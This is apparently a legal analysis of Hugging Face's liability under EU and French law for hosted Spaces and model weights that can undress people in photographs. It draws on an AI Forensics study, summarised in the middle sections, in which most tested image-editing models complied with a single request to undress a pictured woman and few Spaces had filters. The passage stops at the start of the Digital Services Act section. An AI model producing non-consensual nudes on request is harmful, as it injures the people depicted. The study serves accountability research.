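# Hugging Face's legal liability for hosted image tools that create non-consensual nudes

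## What Hugging Face hosts and who controls it

Hugging Face is an American company whose website lets people publish, share and run artificial intelligence models. It has gained more than 18 million users since 2016 (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Users supply most of the site's content by uploading models, building small web applications around them and discussing the results. Some of these applications edit photographs. *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that most of the leading image-editing models it tested would undress the person in a picture on request. Hugging Face did not write these applications, but it stores them and often supplies the computers they run on. Its legal obligations depend a good deal on whether it was only storing an application or also supplying the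 computer when somebody made an image.

Nudification means using AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image. If the person is real and identifiable and has not consented, the result is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that covers nude or sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent, with or without AI. Nudes of invented adults and pictures their subjects agreed to are not NCII. Bouchaud and Semenzin make the same distinction and do not oppose AI-made erotica as such. Sexual images of children are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) regardless of consent, and many laws define CSAM to include AI-generated images.

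### Models, datasets, Spaces and posts

Nearly everything on Hugging Face sits in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. A model repository holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, usually with a page describing what the model does. Anyone can download the weights from a public repository and run the model elsewhere. Dataset repositories hold material for training models. A Space is a web page where visitors can use a model from their browser. The code behind it comes from a user and usually runs on computers Hugging Face supplies, so visitors need very little skill and don't have to install anything. Users also write blog posts and discussion threads, a few of which compare undressing services.

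In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin reported that Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces. When the chipmaker Nvidia announced in September that it would buy the company, it reported more than 3 million models but only 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Neither source explains its counting method. With either count, it is hard to see how staff could review every Space before it goes live.

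### How one image edit runs

When a visitor uploads a photograph to an image-editing Space and types an instruction, the Space author (the user who wrote and published the page) has already decided most of what happens next.

A Space's author writes its program or copies someone else's. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* explains that the code sits in a repository on the company's servers, and that the Space rebuilds and restarts each time the author changes it. The program can be as short as the sample in *Spaces ZeroGPU*, Hugging Face's guide to its shared processors, which takes about a dozen lines to load a model, pass it the visitor's words and return the images. Any check on the words or the images is up to the author, unless the model's own software includes one. Anyone can read the code of a public Space. Authors on a paid plan can instead choose "protected" visibility, which leaves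 the app open to the public but hides the code, so outsiders can't read it to find out whether the Space has a filter.

A Space often runs a model that someone other than its author trained. That person uploaded the weights to a separate repository, and the Space's program fetches them by name. Hugging Face stores both the Space and the weights, and its system detects the link between them when the Space's files name the model. The company can see which weights a Space depends on, at least in those cases.

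Image models generally need a graphics processor (GPU). The author of a Space can rent one from Hugging Face, at prices from $0.40 an hour to $23.50 an hour for a set of eight, or apply to the company for a grant. The free option is ZeroGPU, a pool of GPUs that many Spaces share. When a visitor runs the tool, Hugging Face's system assigns the Space a GPU, runs the author's function on it for up to 60 seconds (or longer if the author has asked for more time), and then takes it back. Free accounts can host two ZeroGPU Spaces once the owner has verified an email address and the account is more than 30 days old. Paying subscribers can host ten, for $9 a month according to Hugging Face's *Subscribe to Pro*.

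Hugging Face counts ZeroGPU use against the visitor's quota rather than the tool author's. It allows two minutes of GPU time a day to someone who has not logged in, five to a free account and 40 to a subscriber, who can buy more at $1 per ten minutes. If an edit took ten seconds, an anonymous visitor could make twelve a day for free, at Hugging Face's expense. This matters for the legal argument because Hugging Face is giving visitors computing time as well as storing files.

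Hugging Face does not always run the model behind a Space. A Space can make ordinary web requests, so its author can build a page that sends the photograph and the prompt to another company's model and displays the result. Hugging Face then hosts the page, while the other company does the inference (running a trained model on new input). A visitor may not be able to tell which company is running the model.

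The visitor supplies the photograph and the prompt, and the author's code determines whether the Space keeps them. A Space's disk is temporary by default, but authors can add lasting storage. In an experiment that relied on this control, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces, logged what visitors submitted and returned an error message instead of an image. A working Space sends the finished image straight to the visitor's browser, with no built-in human review.

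Users can like a Space, but Hugging Face sets the default order in which visitors see image editors, and it can lower an item's ranking.

Several parties can prevent an edit. A Space's author can pause it, make it private or rewrite its code, and whoever published the model weights can withdraw them. Hugging Face has the widest powers. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove content at its sole discretion and close an account with or without cause. A May 2026 version of the terms, archived by the independent service ConductAtlas (2026), also allows it to suspend or end any service without notice. Removal is less effective when copies exist. Any other user can duplicate a public Space into their own account from a menu on the page, and the terms give every user a perpetual licence to reproduce what is in a public repository. The person in the photograph has none of these powers and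 may never learn that the image was edited.

### The content policy

Hugging Face's content policy forbids much of what AI Forensics described. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no changes to it between May and October 2026. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* reproduces the policy's list of restricted content, which includes sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", underage nudity, and any sexual content involving minors.

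Hugging Face's emphasis on consent dates from a 2023 policy revision. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company called consent a core value and applied it both to what users see and to how the site represents people's identities. The two prohibited categories do not cover sexual material if everyone in it has agreed to it. Publishers of adult models can add a "not for all audiences" tag, which displays a warning but does not check visitors' ages. Visitors can click through the warning, according to ConductAtlas.

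Before putting anything on the site, uploaders must also take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists a clause of this kind under Australian users, so the requirement may not apply to everyone. The requirement does not mention non-consensual intimate imagery of adults.

Hugging Face's policy promises "immediate action" on clear violations, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The company can remove or disable the content, suspend or close the account, or leave the item up but make it harder to find, as described in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). It also reserves the right to moderate material outside its list of prohibited content. A user who disagrees with a decision can write to the company's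 legal address or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

Hugging Face's reporting route works tolerably for a broken model or a missing licence, but it looks badly suited to non-consensual nudes. According to the company's *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository picks a reason, such as a legal or ethical issue, and writes a description, and the site opens a public discussion. Reports about a comment go to the moderation team. So if a person used the standard button to report a Space that had produced a nude of her, the Space's author and everyone else could read her complaint. This design fits the preference Hugging Face stated in 2023 for letting users and repository authors settle conflicts between them, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

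It is hard to tell from outside how consistently the company enforces the policy, but the public signs are not encouraging. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that the company says it removes models in breach. It also notes reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual material. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had taken down one model whose publisher openly marketed it for cyberattacks but had left up others with similar marketing. The company did not answer questions about the difference.

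### The company and Nvidia's purchase

Users contract with Hugging Face, Inc., a corporation registered in Delaware. The terms allow it to perform its obligations through affiliates and subsidiaries, but do not identify an establishment in the European Union. This omission matters because the EU's platform rules give most supervision to the member state where a service has its main establishment.

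Hugging Face's terms make users solely responsible for the content they post and require them to cover the company's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim. The terms give the company little protection against anyone who hasn't agreed to them, such as a prosecutor, a regulator, or a person whose photograph a stranger uploaded.

Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 it announced an agreement to acquire the company for $12,930,300,000 and pledged to keep the platform open to models from every developer, with no requirement to use Nvidia hardware. The US Justice Department has since been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The deal was still pending on 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging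 Face Deal* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the target for completion, although some press coverage in November had treated the purchase as done. Until the deal closes, Nvidia is a prospective owner and Hugging Face has the duties of a host.

### Three test cases

This report uses three hypothetical cases to compare different countries' laws. In each case, a user turns a photograph of an adult colleague into a nude image without her consent, using a tool from Hugging Face.

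In Case A, the tool is a popular general image editor. Its author wrote it for ordinary jobs such as removing a background, added no filter, and runs it on Hugging Face's free GPUs. In Case B, the tool is a Space that its author advertises for undressing people, and it also runs on Hugging Face's computers. In Case C, the user downloads model weights that can produce non-consensual nudes from a repository and runs them at home, without using a Space.

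| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose the author gives | General image editing | Undressing people | None needed; the weights are able to do it |
| Where the edit runs | Hugging Face's free GPUs | Hugging Face's computers | The user's own computer |
| Who pays for the computing | Hugging Face | Hugging Face or the author | The user |
| Do the photo and the result pass through Hugging Face's computers? | Yes | Yes | No |
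| What Hugging Face can stop | The Space, its GPU time, its ranking, the accounts | The same | Further downloads only |

The user breaks the content policy in Cases A and B by creating sexual content on the site without consent. It is less clear whether the tool breaks it, because the policy restricts sexual content and an image editor is not obviously sexual content. However, the terms define content to include code, applications and software, which supports the stricter reading that a tool can itself break the policy. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* applied that reading to models built to make pornographic images of named celebrities and judged them all to be in breach. Case B is similar to those models. GitHub, which hosts software code, has a rule specifically for tools. It bans projects "designed for" making NCII or CSAM with synthetic media tools,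 along with projects that encourage or promote it, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. Case B would clearly break a rule like that. Case A probably would not, because its author neither designed nor promoted it for abuse.

Case C gives Hugging Face its best argument for leaving the material up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* pointed out that models that reproduce a real person's likeness make sexual content only if someone chooses to use them that way. Hugging Face never receives the colleague's photograph and cannot know that the user made the image. But it stored the weights and served the download, and it could have declined to do either.

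## What AI Forensics found and how far the findings reach

AI Forensics published its study of Hugging Face on 28 July 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to check the code of popular Spaces for filters their developers had added. They also prompted nine image-editing models to undress a person, and ran dummy Spaces to record what visitors wanted. They say they draw no legal conclusions and are not accusing Hugging Face of being the source of the tools or the images. Any legal argument that uses their numbers therefore has to be made separately, and some of the numbers support weaker conclusions than the press coverage suggested.

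### The code audit

On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task. For the Spaces that output images or video, they used GLM-5.2, a large language model, to search the source code for checks on the input (the visitor's words or photograph) or the output. Only 3% had code that checked the output, and none had code that checked the input. Most of the checks were a standard component of Stable Diffusion (a family of open image models) that raises an error when it detects a sexually explicit picture.

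Bouchaud and Semenzin don't give the total number of Spaces. US Senator Margaret Hassan put it at nearly 500 in a letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. On that estimate, 3% is about 15 Spaces. If image editing counted as one task, the limit of 100 Spaces per task means it supplied at most about a fifth of the total. Many of the others probably generate pictures from written descriptions, not photographs. The 3% is therefore the share among popular image and video Spaces in general, and the share among photo editors could be higher or lower.

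A language model that reads code will make mistakes, and the researchers don't report checking this part of its work by hand. But even if GLM-5.2 had missed as many filters as it found, the share with filters would still be only 6%.

The bigger problem is that a Space's code shows only the filters its author added. A Space that sends photographs to another company's model may have no filter because that company has one. Hugging Face could also run a filter between the visitor and the Space that would not appear in the Space's code. The audit did not cover private or gated Spaces.

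There is decent evidence that Hugging Face had no such filter. Bouchaud told WIRED that the platform had no safeguards of its own and that only developers could add them. The company did not answer WIRED's questions about moderation, but Hassan's letter cites a reported statement by Hugging Face that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Hugging Face would be unlikely to say that if it ran such a filter. The researchers' dummy Spaces also received hundreds of explicit requests, so no filter had blocked those requests. The dummy Spaces never produced images, so they couldn't test for a filter on outputs.

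The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) concluded that Hugging Face enforces its policy on "just 3%" of the tools. But the audit counted Spaces whose creators had added a nudity check, not how often the company enforced its policy. Hugging Face could delete abusive Spaces every day without changing that number much. A nudity check also differs from the company's consent rule, because it also blocks nudes of invented people and of adults who agreed to them.

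In a legal dispute, the audit would help show that Space authors rarely take precautions and that Hugging Face does not make them do so. It would not show that any particular Space is unlawful.

### The capability test

The researchers tested whether the models behind the Spaces could produce nudes, because a missing filter would matter little if they could not. They chose the models behind the top Spaces in the "Image Editing" category under Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to undress her. Seven of the nine models complied, even though the researchers did not try to get around any safeguards.

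According to WIRED, none of the nine tools was presented as a nudification service, and most were advertised as general image editors. The test is therefore good evidence about Case A, the popular editor without a filter, but weaker evidence about Case B, the Space advertised for undressing people. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that they found tools of the second kind running on Hugging Face's own infrastructure when they searched for Spaces with an adult-content tag, but they did not count them or test them separately.

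The nine models tested were the ones a visitor would have seen first, so the result is more informative about what an ordinary visitor would find than about obscure Spaces. Nine is also a small sample. Even if the models had been a random selection of image editors, the share of all editors that would comply could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 97% (a 95% confidence interval). One request was enough to show that seven of the models can do what was asked, but not that the other two are safe, because they might have complied with different wording or on a second attempt.

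Press accounts describe a test of nine Spaces, but Bouchaud and Semenzin describe prompting the models that power them. The difference could matter if a Space had its own filter, although the audit suggests that few did. Testing the models directly also makes the results relevant to Case C, since downloaded weights can do the same things on a home computer.

The test produced no NCII because the woman in the picture did not exist. Using an invented woman weakens the test little, since there is no obvious reason why a model that undresses her would refuse a photograph of a real woman.

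The AI Forensics researchers do not report testing the models on pictures of children, so their evidence about children covers what users asked for, not what the models would have produced. Such tests could themselves have been a crime. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found no legal exemption for them in the United States, and one in England and Wales that was not yet in operation.

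Proof that a tool can make NCII matters more under some laws than others. Mai and colleagues contrast offences that depend on what a tool was made for, as in England and Wales, with a Minnesota law that depends on what the service does. For a purpose-based offence, the seven successes would count for little without evidence of what the tools' makers intended.

### A week of requests

The most striking figures come from the dummy Spaces. In one week they logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. To limit their own exposure to the material, the researchers had Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can read both images and text, classify the submissions. They checked a subset by hand but did not publish an error rate. They reported percentages, which convert to these approximate counts:

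| Type of request | Reported share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits, such as removing a background | 27% of all submissions | 292 |
| Sexual requests | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of those 655 | 622 |
| Sexual requests targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
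| Requests involving a recognisable person | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

The figure for minors is the least certain. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a follow-up published the next month, puts children at "up to 4.5% of cases", or about 49 submissions, while the July figures imply 4.9%, or 53. The paper doesn't explain the small gap, but a few classification errors could produce it, since it is often hard to tell from a photograph whether somebody is 17 or 19. The category also covers different kinds of request. One published example described a child in words, and another came with a photograph of a clothed girl.

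The researchers did not log accounts or internet addresses, to protect visitors' privacy, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. A visitor who reworded a request after an error message could be counted several times, even after the researchers removed duplicates. If people with sexual requests were more persistent than people who wanted a background removed, 73% overstates their share of visitors. But the submissions were in 33 languages, so it is unlikely that only a handful of people sent them.

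Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not marketed their Spaces for adult use. That is reasonable for Spaces that advertise undressing, but less convincing for a well-known general editor, which may attract many more people who want to fix ordinary photographs. A new and obscure Space might get an unusually large share of visitors who are trying one tool after another until something works. The experiment can't settle this, and Hugging Face has not published usage data that could.

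It is also unclear how many of the 655 requests would have produced NCII. Bouchaud and Faddoul think it highly likely that users were trying to make non-consensual images of real people, but they don't know how many of the photographs were AI-generated. Some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. The researchers add that some requests put women in sexualised poses with their clothes on, which not every law would treat as an intimate image. The 655 is best read as an upper limit on the number of attempts to sexualise a real person's photograph without consent. If only one in ten qualified, there would still have been about 65 attempts in a week, on Spaces that nobody had promoted for that purpose.

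Bouchaud and Faddoul report that 96% of the NCII requests involved people who were not public figures. A filter that recognised only celebrities would have missed nearly all of these requests, and so would a policy of relying on complaints from famous victims. Private individuals are much less likely to find out that somebody has edited their picture.

This experiment is most useful as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a company could have expected it. After reading it, Hugging Face could not easily claim surprise that people use unfiltered image editors to undress others. Senator Hassan called the harm foreseeable in her letter, but that is her opinion, not a legal finding. The experiment does not show whether Hugging Face knew of a particular unlawful image, since the requests went to the researchers' own Spaces and produced no images.

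### What the company already knew

Knowledge of a particular item requires more specific information, such as a list of addresses. AI Forensics notified Hugging Face of its findings before publication and incorporated some of the company's feedback, but its report does not mention giving the company a list of Spaces. Whether a report like this gives a host "actual knowledge" under EU law is a separate question. Hugging Face had already received more specific warnings, mostly about a different kind of tool.

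*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable image model variants adapted to depict real people. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing model depict a new subject. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The researchers judged the variants by their names, descriptions and tags, and did not generate any images.

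Nearly all of these files were on Civitai, a rival model-sharing site, where 34,439 carried a "Celebrity" tag and had almost 15 million downloads in total. The researchers found 197 on Hugging Face as of December 2024, with about 77,900 downloads a month in total. The Hugging Face figure is a minimum, because the site had no comparable tag and the researchers searched only for variants of two model families with at least ten downloads a month. Where the study covered the same two families on both sites, deepfake variants made up about 4% of the models on Hugging Face and 18% of those on Civitai. Across both sites, 96% of the deepfake variants depicted women.

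Hawkins and colleagues thought all 197 probably broke a Hugging Face rule against publishing content without the explicit consent of the people it represents. A few months later, 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people. The two may have read different versions, since the current policy dates from April 2025.

Hugging Face's share grew after May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Civitai users began copying the deleted files to Hugging Face, where 404 Media had counted more than 5,000 by July. That count isn't directly comparable with the 197 found seven months earlier, because the uploaders had given the files generic names, which a search by name would have missed. 404 Media traced them with a list of deleted models and their digital fingerprints from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University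 of Zurich. Hugging Face could fairly have said before the article that the pages didn't show what the files were, but afterwards it could look for the copies by fingerprint, which stays the same when somebody renames a file. The company did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment.

More than a week later the models were still up, and Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the ones it had reviewed. One was meant for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been on the site for almost five months. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed some but not all of the listed models and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. After Transformer sent the addresses, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines and asked for reports of specific items.

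Hugging Face removed more content over the following year. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the model of the actress was gone, as was some or all of the content from the other uploaders Transformer had identified. Most of their accounts still existed. Transformer also found a user with more than a dozen tools for making nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. It again sent the links to Hugging Face, which had not commented by publication. The next month, WIRED asked the company about pages promoting nudification services. Some of the pages then disappeared, but WIRED could not tell whether its enquiry was the reason. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people remained.

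Removal from one site has limited effect on determined users. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making such images. Of these, 1,730 mentioned model-hosting sites, a category that includes Hugging Face and Civitai, while 4,014 mentioned ordinary file-sharing services. Mentions of tools and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which may be a delayed reaction to Civitai's ban. The users were fairly technical and preferred to run models at home, as in Case C. Somebody who relies on a free Space would probably find it harder to switch.

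The lists from Transformer are the strongest evidence that Hugging Face knew about particular items, but they covered files made to depict specific famous women. They would not show that the company knew a general photo editor could undress a colleague, as in Case A. The July 2026 study examined that kind of tool. In August, Bouchaud and Faddoul ran an automated detector on the site and still found multiple image-editing Spaces that could undress people.

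## Which images and tools are crimes in EU and French law

Criminal law can forbid an image, an act or a tool. CSAM is the clearest example of a forbidden image, since having a copy is usually a crime whoever made it. For nude deepfakes of adults, EU and French law mostly criminalise publishing the image or sending it to someone without the consent of the person shown, and keeping it privately is generally not a crime. A tool is illegal in itself only if a law makes supplying it an offence. Helping with someone else's crime can also be a crime, and this is the most likely basis for a host's criminal liability.

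### Images of adults: Directive 2024/1385

The EU's criminal rules on deepfakes of adults are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (Directive 2024/1385, 2024). A directive binds governments, which must write its offences into their own criminal law. Resemble AI's *Deepfake laws around the world* gives the deadline as 14 June 2027. Until a country does this, its prosecutors can use only existing national law.

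Article 5 covers anyone who intentionally produces or alters an image so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then makes it publicly accessible online without that person's consent. The conduct must be likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

The offence does not cover images that stay private, so a man who makes a fake nude from a photograph of his colleague and keeps it on his laptop has not committed it. The directive's introductory notes define "accessible to the public" as potentially reaching a number of people. Sharing the image in a large group chat would probably count, but sending it to one friend probably would not.

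It is also unclear whether the directive covers plain nudes. The rule on altered images requires sexually explicit activities, and a woman merely standing naked is not engaged in any. A separate offence covers publishing images of a person's "intimate parts", but a nudification model generates the body, so a defendant could argue that the parts shown aren't the victim's. The directive's introductory notes support a wider reading because they mention sexualised images. The directive only sets a minimum, so national legislators can avoid the problem by writing a broader offence.

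The directive does not make it a crime to offer an undressing tool. Heinz and Batista Cabanas note in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’* that it does not specifically target such apps. The EU has dealt with the tools separately, through the AI Act's ban on nudification systems. Under the directive, a toolmaker or host could be guilty only of inciting, aiding or abetting an offence. If the user never publishes the image, there is no Article 5 offence for Hugging Face to have abetted. The directive does not require states to punish attempts at that offence either.

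Being an American company would not protect Hugging Face from these rules. States must be able to prosecute offences that people commit through online services accessed from their territory, even if the provider is based elsewhere.

The directive also requires states to get published material removed "promptly", though it sets no deadline in hours. National authorities must be able to send hosts binding orders to delete it or block access. A host can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it, and the order lapses if the criminal case ends without a finding that anyone committed an offence. These powers apply to published images, so an authority could use them to make Hugging Face delete a nude deepfake posted in a discussion thread, but not to take down the Space that made it.

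### Images of children: the 2011 directive and its recast

EU law on sexual images of children is older and stricter. Directive 2011/93 requires states to punish producing, distributing and possessing them, even if the images never reach the public. It also covers realistic images of children who don't exist. States may exempt a person who makes a realistic artificial image purely for private use, if no other abuse material was used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. A deepfake of a 16-year-old can fall under both directives, and *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two fit together.

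The EU is replacing the 2011 directive with an updated version called the recast. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position in December 2024. Parliament adopted its own in June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, according to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025). Their negotiators reached a deal on 22 June 2026, which Parliament announced in *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

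That deal was provisional. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* says the Council and Parliament still had to endorse it, after which governments would have three years to change their criminal codes. Even if both had approved the text by the end of 2026, governments would have until around the end of 2029. The recast therefore indicates where the law is going, but a prosecutor could not use it against Hugging Face in late 2026.

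The agreed EU rules cover tools. In *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the internet, describes a new offence of designing, adapting, distributing or supplying AI systems "built specifically" to generate CSAM. It adds that possessing AI-generated CSAM will also become an offence. A European Commission summary, republished by the Spanish documentation centre CDE Almería as *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*, refers to systems "specifically designed or adapted" for the purpose.

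The word "adapted" matters for Hugging Face because it could cover LoRAs as well as whole models. The offence would cover a person who made such a file to generate CSAM, and "distribution and supply" could cover a host that knew what the file was for and kept serving it. The offence would be hard to apply to a general image editor, even one that produces CSAM on request, because nobody designed it to do that. ECPAT's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* lists another new offence, operating an online service for the purpose of sexually abusing children. Hugging Face doesn't operate for that purpose, even if its moderation is careless.

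### French offences

France already punishes more than Directive 2024/1385 requires. A law of May 2024 added Article 226-8-1 to the penal code, which makes it a crime to show the public "or a third party", even just one person, a sexual montage or AI-generated image that uses someone's likeness without their consent. The Ministère de la Justice's *Présentation des dispositions de droit pénal issues de la loi n° 2024-449* (2024), a circular to courts and prosecutors, says the offence applies even if the image is obviously fake or labelled as fake. France's older offence of publishing a deepfake does not cover such images.

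The 2024 offence does not mention making the image. French courts can't add this themselves, because Article 111-3 of the code forbids punishing anyone for an offence whose elements the law does not define (Legifrance, *Code pénal*, 2022). A bill introduced in the Assemblée nationale in 2025 proposed to replace the words about showing the image with "creation, production, distribution or making available". Another article of the bill proposed an offence of creating or offering generative AI models intended to produce child abuse content. A later Assemblée nationale bill also addressed the creation of sexual deepfakes. The bills suggest that their sponsors thought existing law did not cover creation or tools, or at least not clearly.

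Article 227-23 covers any pornographic "image or representation" of a minor, which is wide enough to include AI-made images. Distributing or possessing such an image is a crime, and so is making one in order to distribute it. If the child is under 15, making one is a crime even without any plan to distribute it.

| French offence | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|
| Showing someone a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent | 2 years and €60,000 |
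| The same, through a public online service | 3 years and €75,000 |
| Making, sharing or possessing a sexual image of a minor (2022 code) | 5 years and €75,000 |
| Spreading such an image to the general public online (2022 code) | 7 years and €100,000 |
| Failing to remove CSAM within 24 hours of an official request | 1 year and €250,000 |
| Running a platform for illicit transactions | 7 years and €500,000 |

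The maximum fine for a company is generally five times that for an individual. Courts can also suspend the accounts an offender used to commit certain offences, including those on sexual deepfakes and images of minors, for up to six months, or up to a year for a repeat offender. A platform that fails to block a suspended account faces a €75,000 fine. This would be relevant to Hugging Face if someone posted a deepfake on the site. It is less clear that an account used only to make the image was "used to commit" an offence that consists of sharing it.

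### Complicity and the platform offence

Article 121-7 of the French penal code defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or carry out a crime. The accomplice faces the same maximum sentence as the offender. Because help with preparation counts, supplying the tool that made a deepfake can be complicity in sharing it later. Complicity still requires a main offence, so the supplier is not an accomplice to sharing if nobody shares the deepfake.

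It is harder for a prosecutor to prove that the help was given "knowingly". Knowing that some strangers will misuse a photo editor is very different from knowing that one is helping with a crime. French courts also generally look for a positive act of help rather than a failure to prevent a crime. Hugging Face could argue that leaving a file on a server is only an omission, but that argument is weaker when its computers produce the image. A company is criminally liable only for what its governing bodies or representatives do on its behalf, so a prosecutor would probably have to connect the decision to somebody with authority, not just show that a support inbox received a warning.

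A prosecutor could also argue more directly that when a Space returns a nude image to the visitor, its operator has shown a sexual deepfake to "a third party". This argument seems weak, because the visitor asked for the image, nobody at Hugging Face saw it, and the offence requires intent.

France has a separate offence aimed at platforms, Article 323-3-2, which legislators created in 2023 with dark-web sales of drugs and weapons in mind. According to an explanatory note in the Assemblée nationale, the aim was to reach platforms as well as their buyers and sellers. *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code* (Mullenex, 2026) sets out the conditions. The platform must knowingly let users trade in products, content or services that are manifestly illicit to sell, offer, acquire or possess. It must also either admit only people who hide their connections, as dark-web markets do, or break certain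 legal duties. These include keeping some user data and, under the Digital Services Act, publishing moderation reports, providing a way to report illegal content and telling the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety.

The link to the Digital Services Act came from Pauget's (2025) *Amendement n° 880 (Rect)*. It means that an offence meant for criminal markets can apply to ordinary platforms. Paris prosecutors have started using it in media-related cases but had not yet won one by March 2026. Mullenex expects disputes over what counts as knowledge, such as whether repeated takedown notices are enough, and argues that a failure of moderation alone is not enough. Defendants may also argue that France should have notified the European Commission of the original law, although an investigating judge has rejected that argument.

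For nudification, the main obstacle is the "manifestly illicit" requirement. CSAM clearly meets it. It was doubtful whether a tool for digitally undressing adults did while no law banned offering one, but the AI Act's ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, gives prosecutors a better argument that it does.

### Removal through Pharos

Pharos is the French police service through which the public reports illegal online content. It belongs to the national anti-cybercrime office, OFAC, which in practice makes the official removal requests, according to the Ministère de la Justice. A host has 24 hours to remove CSAM after OFAC asks it to. If the host habitually fails to comply, the fine can rise to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

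OFAC's power to demand removal within 24 hours covers images under Article 227-23, so it does not cover deepfakes of adults. It does not obviously cover tools either. If a Space's page displayed a sexual image of a child as a sample, OFAC could use this power to demand the image's removal. A report to Pharos about a Space with no such image could lead to a criminal investigation, but not to a 24-hour removal demand.

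### Applying the offences to the three cases

In Case A, the general image editor, neither the code nor the weights are illegal in themselves. The user commits a crime in France if he shows anyone the picture of his colleague, while the directive requires states to criminalise this only if he publishes it. To be complicit, Hugging Face would need to know much more than that photo editors can be abused. Suppose the colleague told the company that this user was making deepfakes of her with this Space and posting them, and an executive decided to keep his account running. If the user then made and posted more, complicity would be a serious possibility. The AI Forensics study alone probably would not give a prosecutor a serious case.

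Case B carries more legal risk for everyone involved, even though the French offences on deepfakes and CSAM still don't make the Space's code illegal. The Space's author advertised it for undressing people and can hardly deny knowing what visitors would do with it. A prosecutor would still have to find a deepfake that was made with this Space and shared, because some visitors might have consent or keep the pictures to themselves. Hugging Face could claim ignorance until a responsible person there had read the page. If the company then kept supplying free computing time, it would be knowingly helping people make images of a kind that is a crime to share. It might lose its exemption as a host at about the same time, because that also depends on what it knows.

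The weights in Case C are lawful to host if they are general-purpose, and the 2024 offence does not cover using them at home to make the colleague's picture. If the user later shares the picture, Hugging Face's complicity seems unlikely, because its help ended when he downloaded the weights, perhaps months earlier and before he had chosen a photograph. Complicity would be more likely for the models that Bouchaud and Semenzin describe as specifically designed to undress people, because the company can learn from the description what they are for.

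All three cases change if the person in the photograph is a 14-year-old girl. Making the image is then a crime in France even if the user never shares it, and anyone who knowingly helped him make it can be an accomplice. The general editor and the general-purpose weights would remain lawful, even under the recast. But once the recast became national law, supplying a Space or model adapted to undress children would be an offence, and Hugging Face could commit it by knowingly continuing to distribute one.

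## When a host is exempt from liability under the Digital Services Act

Since 2000, EU law has protected companies that store other people's files from most liability for what those files contain. The protection first came from the e-Commerce Directive and now comes from Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. The DSA kept the older rule nearly unchanged, so rulings on the directive by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, still guide its interpretation. The exemption applies to any type of liability, which should include criminal complicity as well as damages.

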